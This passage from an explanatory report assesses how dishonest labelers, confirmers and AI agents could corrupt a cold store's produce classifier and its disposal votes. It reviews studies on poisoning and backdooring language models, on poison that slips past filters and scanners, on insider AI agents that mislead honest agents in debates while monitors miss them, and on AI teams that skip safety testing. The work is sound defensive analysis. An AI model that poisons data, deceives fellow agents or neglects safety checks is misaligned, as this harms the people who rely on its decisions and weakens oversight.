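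Some of these early attacks needed no trigger. In RankPoison, an attack from 2023, a dishonest annotator flips selected rankings so that longer answers win. The trained models wrote noticeably longer answers but otherwise behaved much as before. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), by Baumgärtner and colleagues, poisoned rankings making up 1 to 5 percent of the dataset led models to bring up a chosen subject and describe it favorably or unfavorably.

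*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark on which the effect of poisoning grew log-linearly with the poisoned share of the data, so each tenfold increase in the share added about the same amount. Going from 0.1 to 1 percent would do about as much as going from 1 to 10 percent, so the first few poisoned rankings do the most harm per ranking. A dishonest annotator could therefore poison a much smaller share and lose only part of the effect.

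A recent experiment suggests that it matters which rankings are changed, as well as how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) began with about 102,000 ranked pairs of answers, most of them about safety. They looked inside a trained reward model to find the pairs that did most to teach it safe behavior, flipped the rankings in a small fraction of those, and trained new reward models. Without any trigger, the new models scored substantially lower on safety and almost the same on ordinary chat.

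An annotator would rarely have such a good guide to which rankings matter, and would see only some of the pairs. The experiment also tested only the reward model, and Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that corrupting a reward model is easier than corrupting the language model that learns from it.

User ratings give each person even less control, but the effects can last. GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because of ratings from people who meant no harm. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied a malicious user in *LLM Hypnosis*. They found that a single user could prompt a model and rate its answers up or down to make it more likely to repeat false facts or write insecure code, even when other people asked the questions. This user could choose the prompts, which is a large advantage over a shop manager who can only rate deliveries. The attack works only if the company trains on the ratings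 without diluting or checking them first.

### Tilts without a trigger

A backdoor and a tilt differ partly in how common the trigger is. People rarely type a string of rare symbols by accident, but they often mention politicians. In 2023, Wan and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a chosen name or phrase as negative. When the trigger is a person's name, the result is a lasting bias against that person.

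Abbas and colleagues went further and used a whole dialect as the trigger. They fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions plus a few prompts in African American English, which they paired with hostile, stereotyped answers. When these made up 1 percent of the data, or about 40 of 4,000 examples, the model with 1 billion parameters became markedly more toxic in response to that dialect. Its answers to standard English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the larger model. People who use the dialect would set off the bias by writing as they normally do, and if they were a small minority of users, the average toxicity might look fine. However, the poisoned examples were openly offensive, so even a simple filter would probably have caught many of them.

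The best test of a tilt with no trigger at all concerns brands. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added short questions and answers to the pretraining text that favored one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in which brand they praised, and recorded how often it found the favored brand's sentence more probable. An unpoisoned model did so slightly more than half the time. The poison raised that figure by these percentage points:

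| Share of poisoned tokens | 65 million parameters | The same after fine-tuning | 1.3 billion parameters | The same after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, a tiny share of poisoned data was enough to bias the larger model. Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the bias, and removed more in larger models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor, which survived best in the largest model. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of poison, so model size may not fully explain the difference. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, the two or three points of bias left in the larger model might be partly due to chance.

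The number of poisoned tokens may matter for this kind of bias too. A model with 709 million parameters shifted by 11.1 points after training on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, which made up 0.001 percent of its data. The smallest model shifted by 9.5 points after training on about 260,000, which made up 0.01 percent. This is only weak evidence, because the larger model may learn more from each example. But few web pages compare Citroën with Renault, so the poisoned text had little honest text to compete with, whatever its share of the training data.

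A different experiment found that the share of poisoned data was decisive. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, asked one model to answer ordinary requests briefly while secretly favoring a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as a temperature conversion or a one-line definition. They then fine-tuned other models on up to 52,000 of these answers. When asked for favorites, such as a favorite president or country, these models often named the target, while models trained on clean data hardly ever did. Earlier research had found that traits pass between models in this way mainly when both start from the same base model, but here the bias passed between models from different companies.

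In the main tests, all the fine-tuning data was poisoned. When the researchers diluted it, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so doubling the count made no difference when the share stayed at 40 percent. Open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, carried far more of the bias than questions with one right answer. Both results make sense if the bias lies in many small word choices, which clean examples can outweigh.

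No single labeler in the cold store could reach 40 percent. But if the operator replaced all forty labelers with one AI model, that model would supply every label, and any preference it had could pass into the classifier. Nobody has shown this happening with photographs of pears, where each label is one of two words and leaves little room for hidden signals.

### What filters miss

Companies filter their training data, but mostly for quality. Graf and colleagues estimated how many poisoned comments on public web pages would get through. In their sample, 3.4 percent of pages had a comment section. About 72 percent of comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed an openly published set of filters. Multiplied together, these rates give a comment on a random page about a 0.13 percent chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, an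 attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through.

The filters rejected most pages with poisoned comments, but they also rejected most pages with ordinary comments, only 7.2 percent of which passed. Whether a comment was poisoned made little difference. The researchers simulated the comments to avoid harming real websites, where spam protection might block many such comments.

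Some companies have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A false claim reads like any other sentence, so an accurate paraphrase will keep it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran published poisoning attacks through common filters, and the poisoned text passed at close to the rate of clean text. They then looked for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated pages. The public archive Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in two of its crawls, and one ended up in FineWeb, a widely used training set built from the archive. Filters reduce how much junk gets in, but an attacker can make up for that by producing more of it.

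Draganov and colleagues gave the defender much better information than any real one would have. One filter was a language model that knew the target, the method and the model that had produced the poison. It still flagged at most 5.8 percent of the poisoned examples, about as many as similar filters wrongly flagged in clean data. The same kind of filter caught every example of a cruder backdoor with a strange trigger word. The researchers also tried rewriting every answer, and a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. For GPT-4.1 Mini, these were the percentages of questions in which the model still named the target:

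| Defense | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of the examples | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% |
| Filter that knew about the attack | 68% | 46% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer | 24% | 32% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 0% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the benefit of rewriting marginal. That seems too harsh for this model, because rewriting cut the effect by at least half for three of the four targets. But it strengthened the effect for the fourth, and a defender who didn't know the target couldn't tell whether rewriting would help or hurt. The researchers did not test whether people reading the data would notice anything.

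Asking the finished model direct questions worked better. When the tilted models were asked about their favorite things, an AI judge found something odd in every test, compared with 30 percent of tests of a clean model. An automated audit that held longer conversations could hardly distinguish the tilted models from the clean one. But direct questions worked much less well when the bias depended on a trigger.

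Backdoors need different tools. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that several kinds of safety training had failed to remove them in earlier experiments. Microsoft built a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. A consistent bias has no trigger to reconstruct, so this scanner would probably miss it.

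All these filters check the text for problems. They have almost nothing to detect when a labeler in the cold store is dishonest, because the photograph is real and "spoiled" is a normal label.

### What one labeler in forty could change

The amounts that worked in these experiments, which are not necessarily the smallest possible, fall into a rough pattern:

| What the attacker controlled | Backdoor | Steady tilt |
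|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | 250 documents, for every size of model tested | 0.001% of tokens, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect |
| Fine-tuning examples | About the same count, however much clean data there was | 40% of the examples, with share deciding |
| Rankings of answers | 0.5% with DPO, about 5% with a reward model | 1–5% |

One labeler's 2.5 percent is five times the share used to plant a backdoor through DPO, and over 15,000 times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data. But the comparison exaggerates what a single dishonest labeler could do to the classifier, because the attackers in those experiments could put the trigger into their examples, while a labeler can't choose the photographs.

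Suppose an accomplice puts the same sticker on 200 crates, hoping the classifier will learn to label any crate with that sticker as fresh. If the store assigns photographs at random, the dishonest labeler will see about five of them. The other 195 go to people who label what they see, so the training data doesn't link the sticker to freshness. The attack becomes realistic only if the dishonest labeler handles most of the photographs showing the sticker.

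A steady tilt faces the same competition from honest labels, and a simple calculation shows how much. Imagine a group of doubtful pears that look alike, so the classifier gives them all whichever label is more common in the training data. Honest labelers call a fraction p of them spoiled. A dishonest labeler who handles a fraction s of the group calls every one spoiled. The fraction with that label is then

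p × (1 − s) + s

If p is 40 percent, the classifier should accept these pears. Whether it does depends on s:

| Dishonest labeler's share of the doubtful pears | Labeled spoiled if p is 40% | Classifier's verdict | Lowest p at which the labeler can tip the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 41.5% | Fresh | 48.7% |
| 10% | 46% | Fresh | 44.4% |
| 25% | 55% | Spoiled | 33.3% |
| 50% | 70% | Spoiled | Just above 0% |

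With 2.5 percent of the labels, the dishonest labeler can change the verdict only where honest people are almost evenly split. With half of them, as when two people label all the pears, the labeler can get nearly any kind of pear judged spoiled if honest colleagues ever call it spoiled. The formula depends on the labeler's share of the labels, not on how many there are, so hiring more labelers and mixing up their assignments helps against this kind of tilt. It would do little against a backdoor whose trigger appears only in the attacker's examples.

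The calculation leaves out two things that could make matters worse. A store might reject produce at an estimated spoilage chance well below 50 percent, such as 40 percent, which would put groups of pears just below that threshold at risk. Real classifiers also learn from similar pictures, so false labels on one kind of pear can affect how another kind is classified. Neither effect always favors the attacker, and honest labels also influence how similar pears are classified.

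Published percentages are therefore a poor guide to the store's own risk, but the operator can measure it. The operator can copy a month of carefully checked labels, change 50 of those on doubtful produce from fresh to spoiled, train one classifier on each version, and count the crates that the two classify differently. Two classifiers trained on the same data can also disagree slightly by chance, so each version needs several training runs. Repeating the test with twice as many clean labels and the same 50 false ones would show whether the number of false labels or their share of the data matters more. If the number of crates classified differently falls by about half, the effect depends mainly on share, and adding honest labelers is a real defense.

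## Setting up confirmers so that one dishonest member cannot decide

The cold store can retrain a biased classifier, but it can't bring back stock it has thrown away. So five confirmers vote on every disposal the AI proposes, and three must approve.

Suppose an honest confirmer wrongly approves a bad disposal 10 percent of the time, and the five make their mistakes independently. A bad disposal goes through if at least three of them err, which has a probability of

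10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. The vote is roughly twelve times as reliable as one confirmer.

If one confirmer is dishonest and approves everything, two mistakes among the other four are enough, and the failure rate rises to 5.2 percent. If both confirmers from the same agency are dishonest, it reaches 27 percent.

A dishonest confirmer can do far more harm by persuading the others than by voting. If one of the five sways the other four so that each errs 30 percent of the time instead of 10, the failure rate reaches 35 percent. Suppose the AI proposes 200 bad disposals in a year. About 2 would go through with five honest confirmers, 10 with one dishonest confirmer who only votes, and 70 with one who also sways the others.

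With one dishonest confirmer and two who approve everything without looking, every bad disposal goes through.

If the confirmers gave scores instead of votes, the operator could combine the scores with a median or trimmed mean. These methods resisted dishonest AI evaluators better than a simple average did in tests reported in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

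### Confirmers that make the same mistakes

AI confirmers are cheap, so an operator might replace all five people with AI models. Five copies of one model would usually give the same answer when given the same photograph, so the failure rate would return to about 10 percent.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth, using a standard formula:

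effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The measured φ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the first five to 1.96.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

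A simple calculation shows what such a correlation would do to the cold store. Suppose all five confirmers are honest, but in 39 percent of cases they answer as one, and otherwise they err independently. The share of bad disposals that go through is then:

| Approvals needed | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Five copies that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 4.4% | 10% |
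| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 3.9% | 10% |

Requiring more approvals is extremely effective against independent mistakes but does almost nothing to prevent shared ones. Five similar models are likely to share mistakes, so requiring all of them to approve would add little protection.

Buying the models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies. The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, which might explain some shared errors, but the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on a separate task with definite right answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for legal questions. When several models got a question wrong,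 on average 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Kohli tested models that are now at least a year old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be even more alike, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Human labelers' mistakes were less alike, and Kohli estimated that ten labelers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data.

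### Agreeing on the votes without a trusted center

So far everyone has seen the same five votes. That is easy to arrange if the confirmers trust one computer to collect the votes. If they only message each other, a dishonest confirmer can tell one colleague "approve" and another "refuse".

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out when honest members can agree despite dishonest ones. Byzantine sources are named after the paper's story of generals and traitors. The paper requires all honest members to record the same value for each vote, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent.

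Three members can't reliably agree on how each of them voted if one is dishonest. Suppose A tells B "approve", and C tells B that A voted "refuse". B can't tell whether C is misreporting the vote or A sent two different ones. B has to record "approve" in case A is honest. But if A did send "refuse" to C, then C has to record "refuse" for the same reason. B and C, both honest, would then have different records of A's vote, and one might release the stock for disposal while the other holds it back.

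Adding a fourth member solves the problem. The three who hear from A tell each other what they heard, and each takes the majority of the three values. If A is honest and one receiver lies about A's vote, the other two values are still correct and form the majority. If A is the dishonest member and sends different votes, the three receivers are all honest, so they share the same three values and reach the same result.

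In general, agreement through unsigned messages requires more than three times as many members as traitors. Five confirmers can tolerate one traitor, but tolerating two requires seven confirmers. Members also have to repeat what others told them, so the number of messages grows quickly. Under the paper's method, recording all the votes on one disposal takes 80 messages for five members with one traitor, and 1,092 for seven members with two.

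Signatures remove the one-third limit. If nobody can forge or alter an honest member's signed vote, B and C can show each other what A signed, and two conflicting votes show that A lied. Honest members can then agree no matter how many others are dishonest. The proof assumes that messages arrive and that members notice when one is missing. Members also need a default for a missing vote. The generals' default was to retreat, and the store's could be to keep the stock.

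If a network can delay messages indefinitely, members can't tell whether another member is silent or just slow, so the one-third limit applies again even when members sign their messages. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a method fast enough for practical use on networks like the internet.

Every member that fails counts toward the limit, whatever the reason, so shared mistakes matter too. Engineers sometimes have several teams write separate versions of the same program so that one error won't affect them all. But a blog post about Castro and Liskov's work, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), warns that developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

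A cold store can usually avoid these protocols by collecting signed votes on one computer and showing everyone the full list. It needs the protocols only if a dishonest person might control that computer. Signatures are useful in either case, and would have stopped the trick in Project Vend, where an employee told the shop's AI how a group of colleagues had voted.

None of this guarantees that the agreed value is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method only ensures that every processor uses the same ones. If biased thermometer readings make a pallet of good pears look spoiled, five honest confirmers can all agree to throw it away.

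"The Byzantine Generals Problem" is less concerned about votes, because a few traitors can change a majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad." That may be reasonable for a battle plan, where opinions differ, but it doesn't suit pears, which are either spoiled or not. If two of four honest confirmers approve a bad disposal, the vote is evenly split, and the two who approved it are wrong.

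### Tests with a dishonest AI agent

The 1982 proofs assume that honest members follow the procedure exactly, which AI agents that talk to each other in ordinary language often fail to do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number to all the others and gave a reason. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had any reason to prefer one number over another.

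Even with no dishonest agents, only 41.6 percent of 600 games ended in a valid agreement. The larger of the two models tested, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4 percent of games and the smaller one in 15.8 percent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Warning the larger model that there might be traitors, when there were none, reduced its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

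The researchers then added one to four dishonest agents to eight honest ones. Agreement became even rarer, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They seldom settled on an invalid number. But the dishonest agents had instructions to prevent agreement, not to push the group toward a particular number, so the experiment is better evidence about whether they can block a decision than about whether they can steer the group to a wrong one. The models were also small, and stronger ones may agree more easily.

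In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a defense called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent answers a question and sends its answer to the others. It then scores the answers it receives, ignores the worst of those that score below its own, up to a set number, and revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on how confident each sender claimed to be, so a dishonest agent could exploit it by claiming to be certain.

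Most tests used seven agents: four strong, two weak but honest, and one dishonest. In the competition problems from HMMT, three were dishonest and the four honest ones were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. When every agent could talk to every other for six rounds, the strong agents' accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | Before talking | After, trusting claimed confidence | After, with receivers scoring answers |
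|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| Common sense | 53% | 38% | 56% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 100% | 10% | 93% |

A confirmer's own claim to be sure is no safeguard. Scoring by the receivers worked far better, but on both sets of competition problems the strong agents would still have done better to keep their first answers. The method also needs 91 model calls for seven agents over six rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote. The dishonest agents were crude and only passed on a weak model's answers with false confidence. Lee and colleagues add that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong.

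A more skillful opponent gets past this defense. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, put one dishonest insider into a debate with three honest agents. The agents first answered a multiple-choice question separately, then read each other's answers and arguments and revised their own, over three rounds. The insider argued for a chosen wrong answer. Only the honest agents' final answers counted, so the insider could do harm only by persuading them.

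Over 400 questions, each debated three times, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 69 to 25 percent. The strongest earlier attack had reduced it to 43 percent. The defenses gave these results:

| Defense | Accuracy without the insider | Accuracy with the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| CP-WBFT | 68% | 32% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 68% | 37% |
| W-MSR, a numerical filter | 68% | 46% |
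| Adversarial training | 71% | 69% |

The first three defenses are meant to filter out bad messages. An argument that changes an agent's answer will probably also earn a high score from that agent, which would explain why scoring helped so little.

Adversarial training changes the honest agents instead. Ju and colleagues collected debates in which the insider was active and trained the honest agents to prefer the answers they had given without it. This almost completely removed the insider's effect and also protected the agents against the strongest earlier attack, which they had not seen in training, without making them less accurate in ordinary debates. But the researchers did not let the insider adapt to the trained agents, so the defense may be weaker against an opponent who knows about it.

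An AI monitor that read the debates was little help. It identified the insider in 13 percent of them and accused someone in 20.5 percent of debates with no insider.

The honest agents in these debates used a small model, with nine billion parameters, and the attack failed on one of the six other models tried in a separate number game. The 35 percent figure for the cold store is therefore a guess about how persuasive a colleague might be. The guess isn't extreme, since the error rate of the store's honest confirmers rose from 10 to 30 percent, while that of the agents in the debates rose from 31 to 75 percent.

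### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

Groups can also become less careful when every member is honest. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for when each person does less because others are there to act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in AI agents by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

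The job was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

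Teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer of its dangerous mistakes. When they did find one, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some agents treated it as another agent's job. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smaller and the explanation fitted less well.

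The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, telling the reviewers to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, but none of these worked reliably. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the job of checking the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

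The experiment covered only Claude models, and its agents were building something, whereas confirmers only approve or refuse. But five confirmers could easily fall into the same habit, each assuming that another has looked inside the crate. For each disposal, the store could name one confirmer who must open the crate and record its contents. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their safety lead wide powers, which would be risky if the lead might be dishonest. The store's lead should be able to stop a disposal but not to approve one alone. Choosing the lead at random for each disposal would prevent anyone from arranging to be the lead when it matters.

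### Choosing how the confirmers vote

The store's confirmers currently vote in turn and can see earlier votes. The easiest improvement is to have them all vote in secret before any discussion, because discussion quickly erodes the independence that makes their votes useful. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that after twelve rounds of debate, three AI agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each agent reconsidered alone.

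The agreement that follows a discussion may have little to do with good arguments. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a panel of AI judges who were unanimous in 25 percent of cases when they voted blind, and in many more after one round of debate. Showing the judges random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69 percent of that increase. Asking them to reconsider their verdicts without seeing any colleagues' views produced about 80 percent of it.

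Discussion can still be useful, because one confirmer may have noticed something the others missed. Theorists disagree about its average effect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one theory in which debate can beat the first vote under certain conditions, and another in which it leaves expected accuracy unchanged. The effect may depend partly on whether members voice their disagreements. According to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), a group that does so can recover even from a wrong initial majority, while one that hides its disagreements may settle on a wrong answer.

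The store could keep most of the benefit by letting discussion turn an approval into a refusal, but never the reverse. A persuasive insider could then block disposals but couldn't talk anyone into approving one, so the failure rate would stay at 5.2 percent instead of rising to 35 percent. If the discussion brings up new evidence for a disposal, the AI can attach that evidence and propose the disposal again later for a new secret vote.

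Since models from different companies share so many errors, the operator should also vary the evidence each confirmer sees. One confirmer could judge the photographs, another could judge the temperature history, and a third could open the crate. A misleading photograph would then fool only one of them. Kohli considers it an open question whether mixing people with AI models restores independence, so the operator would have to measure how often the confirmers err together.

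The last choice is the quorum, or how many approvals a disposal needs. A higher quorum stops more bad disposals but also blocks more good ones. Suppose honest confirmers wrongly refuse a good disposal 10 percent of the time, and all honest mistakes are independent:

| Approvals needed | Bad disposals approved, all honest | Bad disposals approved, one dishonest | Good disposals blocked, all honest | Good disposals blocked, one dishonest |
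|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.2% | 0.86% | 5.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.37% | 8.1% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 41% | 100% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 2.6% | 11% |

The dishonest confirmer always approves in the third column and always refuses in the last. Requiring unanimity would let that confirmer steer the store by blocking every disposal. Spoiled pears would stay on the shelves, where they could spoil others. Requiring five approvals out of seven is better than four out of five in every column, but it requires two more confirmers, and the improvement depends on their mistakes being independent of the others'.

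With only five confirmers, the store can reduce the drawbacks of a higher quorum by having the operator inspect the crate when the vote is close. Four or more approvals would allow the disposal, exactly three would require an inspection, and two or fewer would refuse it. If all the confirmers are honest, the operator would have to inspect about 7 percent of the good disposals, and fewer than 1 percent would be wrongly refused. If one confirmer approves everything, the operator would inspect 4.9 percent of the bad disposals, and only 0.37 percent would be allowed without inspection.

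## Auditing contributors and acting on what is found

Secret votes and higher quorums limit what one dishonest contributor can achieve, but they leave that person in place. To find the person, the operator has to compare each contributor's work with something more reliable. This is easy for the validators, because the operator can check them against a trusted thermometer every five minutes, but much harder for the labelers, because somebody has to look at each item again.

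Suppose an ordinary labeler gets 5 percent of labels wrong, half by marking fresh items spoiled and half by marking spoiled items fresh. One labeler who wants more produce rejected also marks another 3 percent of items spoiled when they are fresh. At 500 labels a month, that adds 15 wrong labels.

### Repeated labels and gold items

The cheapest check is to give the same photographs to two labelers and see how often they disagree. Two ordinary labelers will disagree on about 9.5 percent of photographs, and an ordinary labeler and the dishonest one on about 12.2 percent. The operator would need roughly 790 shared photographs to tell these rates apart reliably. That is about twice as many as it would need using photographs whose correct labels it already knew, because the second labeler's mistakes also cause disagreements.

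With three labels per item, the operator can also take a majority vote. Two labelers who agree beforehand to say "spoiled" will outvote an honest third. If the store picks three of its forty labelers at random for each item, a particular pair will both label only about one item in 260. But if the same two people label all the pears, they can outvote the third labeler every time.

A gold item is a task with a known correct answer, mixed into ordinary work to measure a contributor's accuracy. That answer doesn't depend on other labelers, so a colluding majority can't change it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that gold items should have very certain answers and look like ordinary items. They also found that extra gold items help less when people adjust their effort to the test. The company's loss then shrinks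 roughly with the inverse square root of the number of gold items, so quadrupling them only about halves it.

A labeler in the cold store who slants only the doubtful pears will get every obviously fresh or rotten one right, so testing with obvious pears won't reveal the bias. The operator needs photographs that look doubtful but have a definite answer. It can get them by photographing pears and then cutting them open.

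Labelers may also learn to recognize the gold items. These are expensive to make, so companies reuse a small set, and workers who compare notes can spot the repeated ones. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, simulated this using the records of a real job in which 336 people had labeled political texts. When all the workers shared what they saw and spent time only on suspected gold items, their average accuracy on gold items stayed above the 70 percent pass mark. With few gold items, they could finish in about a fifth of the usual time. If only 10 percent of the workers had taken part, the time saved would have been negligible.

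Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In a separate experiment, workers who could see which items were gold spent more time on those items but did not neglect the rest.

The store can avoid the problem by choosing which labels to check after the labelers have finished, so that labelers at work can't tell which items will be checked.

### Estimating everyone's errors together

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Its example is patient records, where different observers may record the same fact differently. The method, now called Dawid-Skene, estimates each person's error pattern and the true labels together. In the cold store, a labeler's error pattern consists of how often they call spoiled items spoiled and how often they call fresh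 items spoiled.

The method usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting each labeler's errors against it. It then alternates between two steps, which Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) set out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability that each item is really spoiled.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each labeler's error rates and the overall share of spoiled items.

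It stops when the numbers hardly change from one repetition to the next.

Suppose labeler A calls one pear fresh, while B and C call it spoiled. The current estimates are that 20 percent of pears are spoiled, that A recognizes 90 percent of spoiled pears and wrongly rejects 5 percent of fresh ones, and that B and C each recognize 95 percent but wrongly reject 20 percent. The first step compares two products:

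spoiled: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.018

fresh: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.030

The probability that the pear is spoiled is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.030), or about 37 percent. The result goes against the majority because B and C say "spoiled" too easily. In the second step, this pear adds 0.37 to both B's and C's counts of spoiled pears correctly rejected and 0.63 to both their counts of fresh pears wrongly rejected.

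This makes the Dawid-Skene method well suited to labelers with a consistent bias. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared it with majority voting in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item, some of them from adversaries. Dawid-Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when labelers erred more in one direction than the other. A simpler method that gave each labeler a single reliability score identified the adversaries only when each item had at least five votes.

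The result can depend on the starting point. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the two steps lead only to a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve, though a very different solution might be better. If most labelers of some kind of produce are wrong at the start, the method may rate the honest minority as unreliable. *AGORA* (2026), which studies how to combine ratings by AI judges, adds that the model behind Dawid-Skene is wrong when quality is a matter of degree, as ripeness is. The paper's own method beats a plain average in every case where Dawid-Skene does.

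### Labelers who collude or lie selectively

Dawid-Skene assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently. If C simply copied B in the example, C's vote would add no information, and the probability that the pear is spoiled would be 11 percent instead of 37. The method counts the copied vote as independent evidence, so it gives too much weight to a group that coordinates its answers.

If at least half of the raters are dishonest, they can make the right answer impossible to find from the labels alone. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that some of the dishonest raters can exactly match the honest raters' consistency and rate of disagreement, but with the items shuffled. The manager then sees two equally convincing groups that disagree about which items are good.

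A few ratings by the manager can show which raters are honest. Honest raters roughly agree, so they form one large group. If 30 percent of raters are honest, for example, at most three separate groups can be that large, and the manager can rate some items personally and compare each group's ratings with those. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the number of items the manager must check doesn't grow with the number of raters. The manager rates last, so dishonest raters can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

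The guarantee needs far more labels from everyone else than the cold store has. Suppose 90 percent of labelers are honest and the store wants to pick out the better half of its produce, with average quality within 0.1 of the best possible on a scale from 0 to 1. If we leave out the unknown constants, the formulas give about 600 items for the manager to label but 27,000 for each labeler, which is more than four years' work. The researchers say the second number could probably be lower. The lesson for a small store is to collect some trusted labels of its own, because no method of comparing labelers with each other can replace them.

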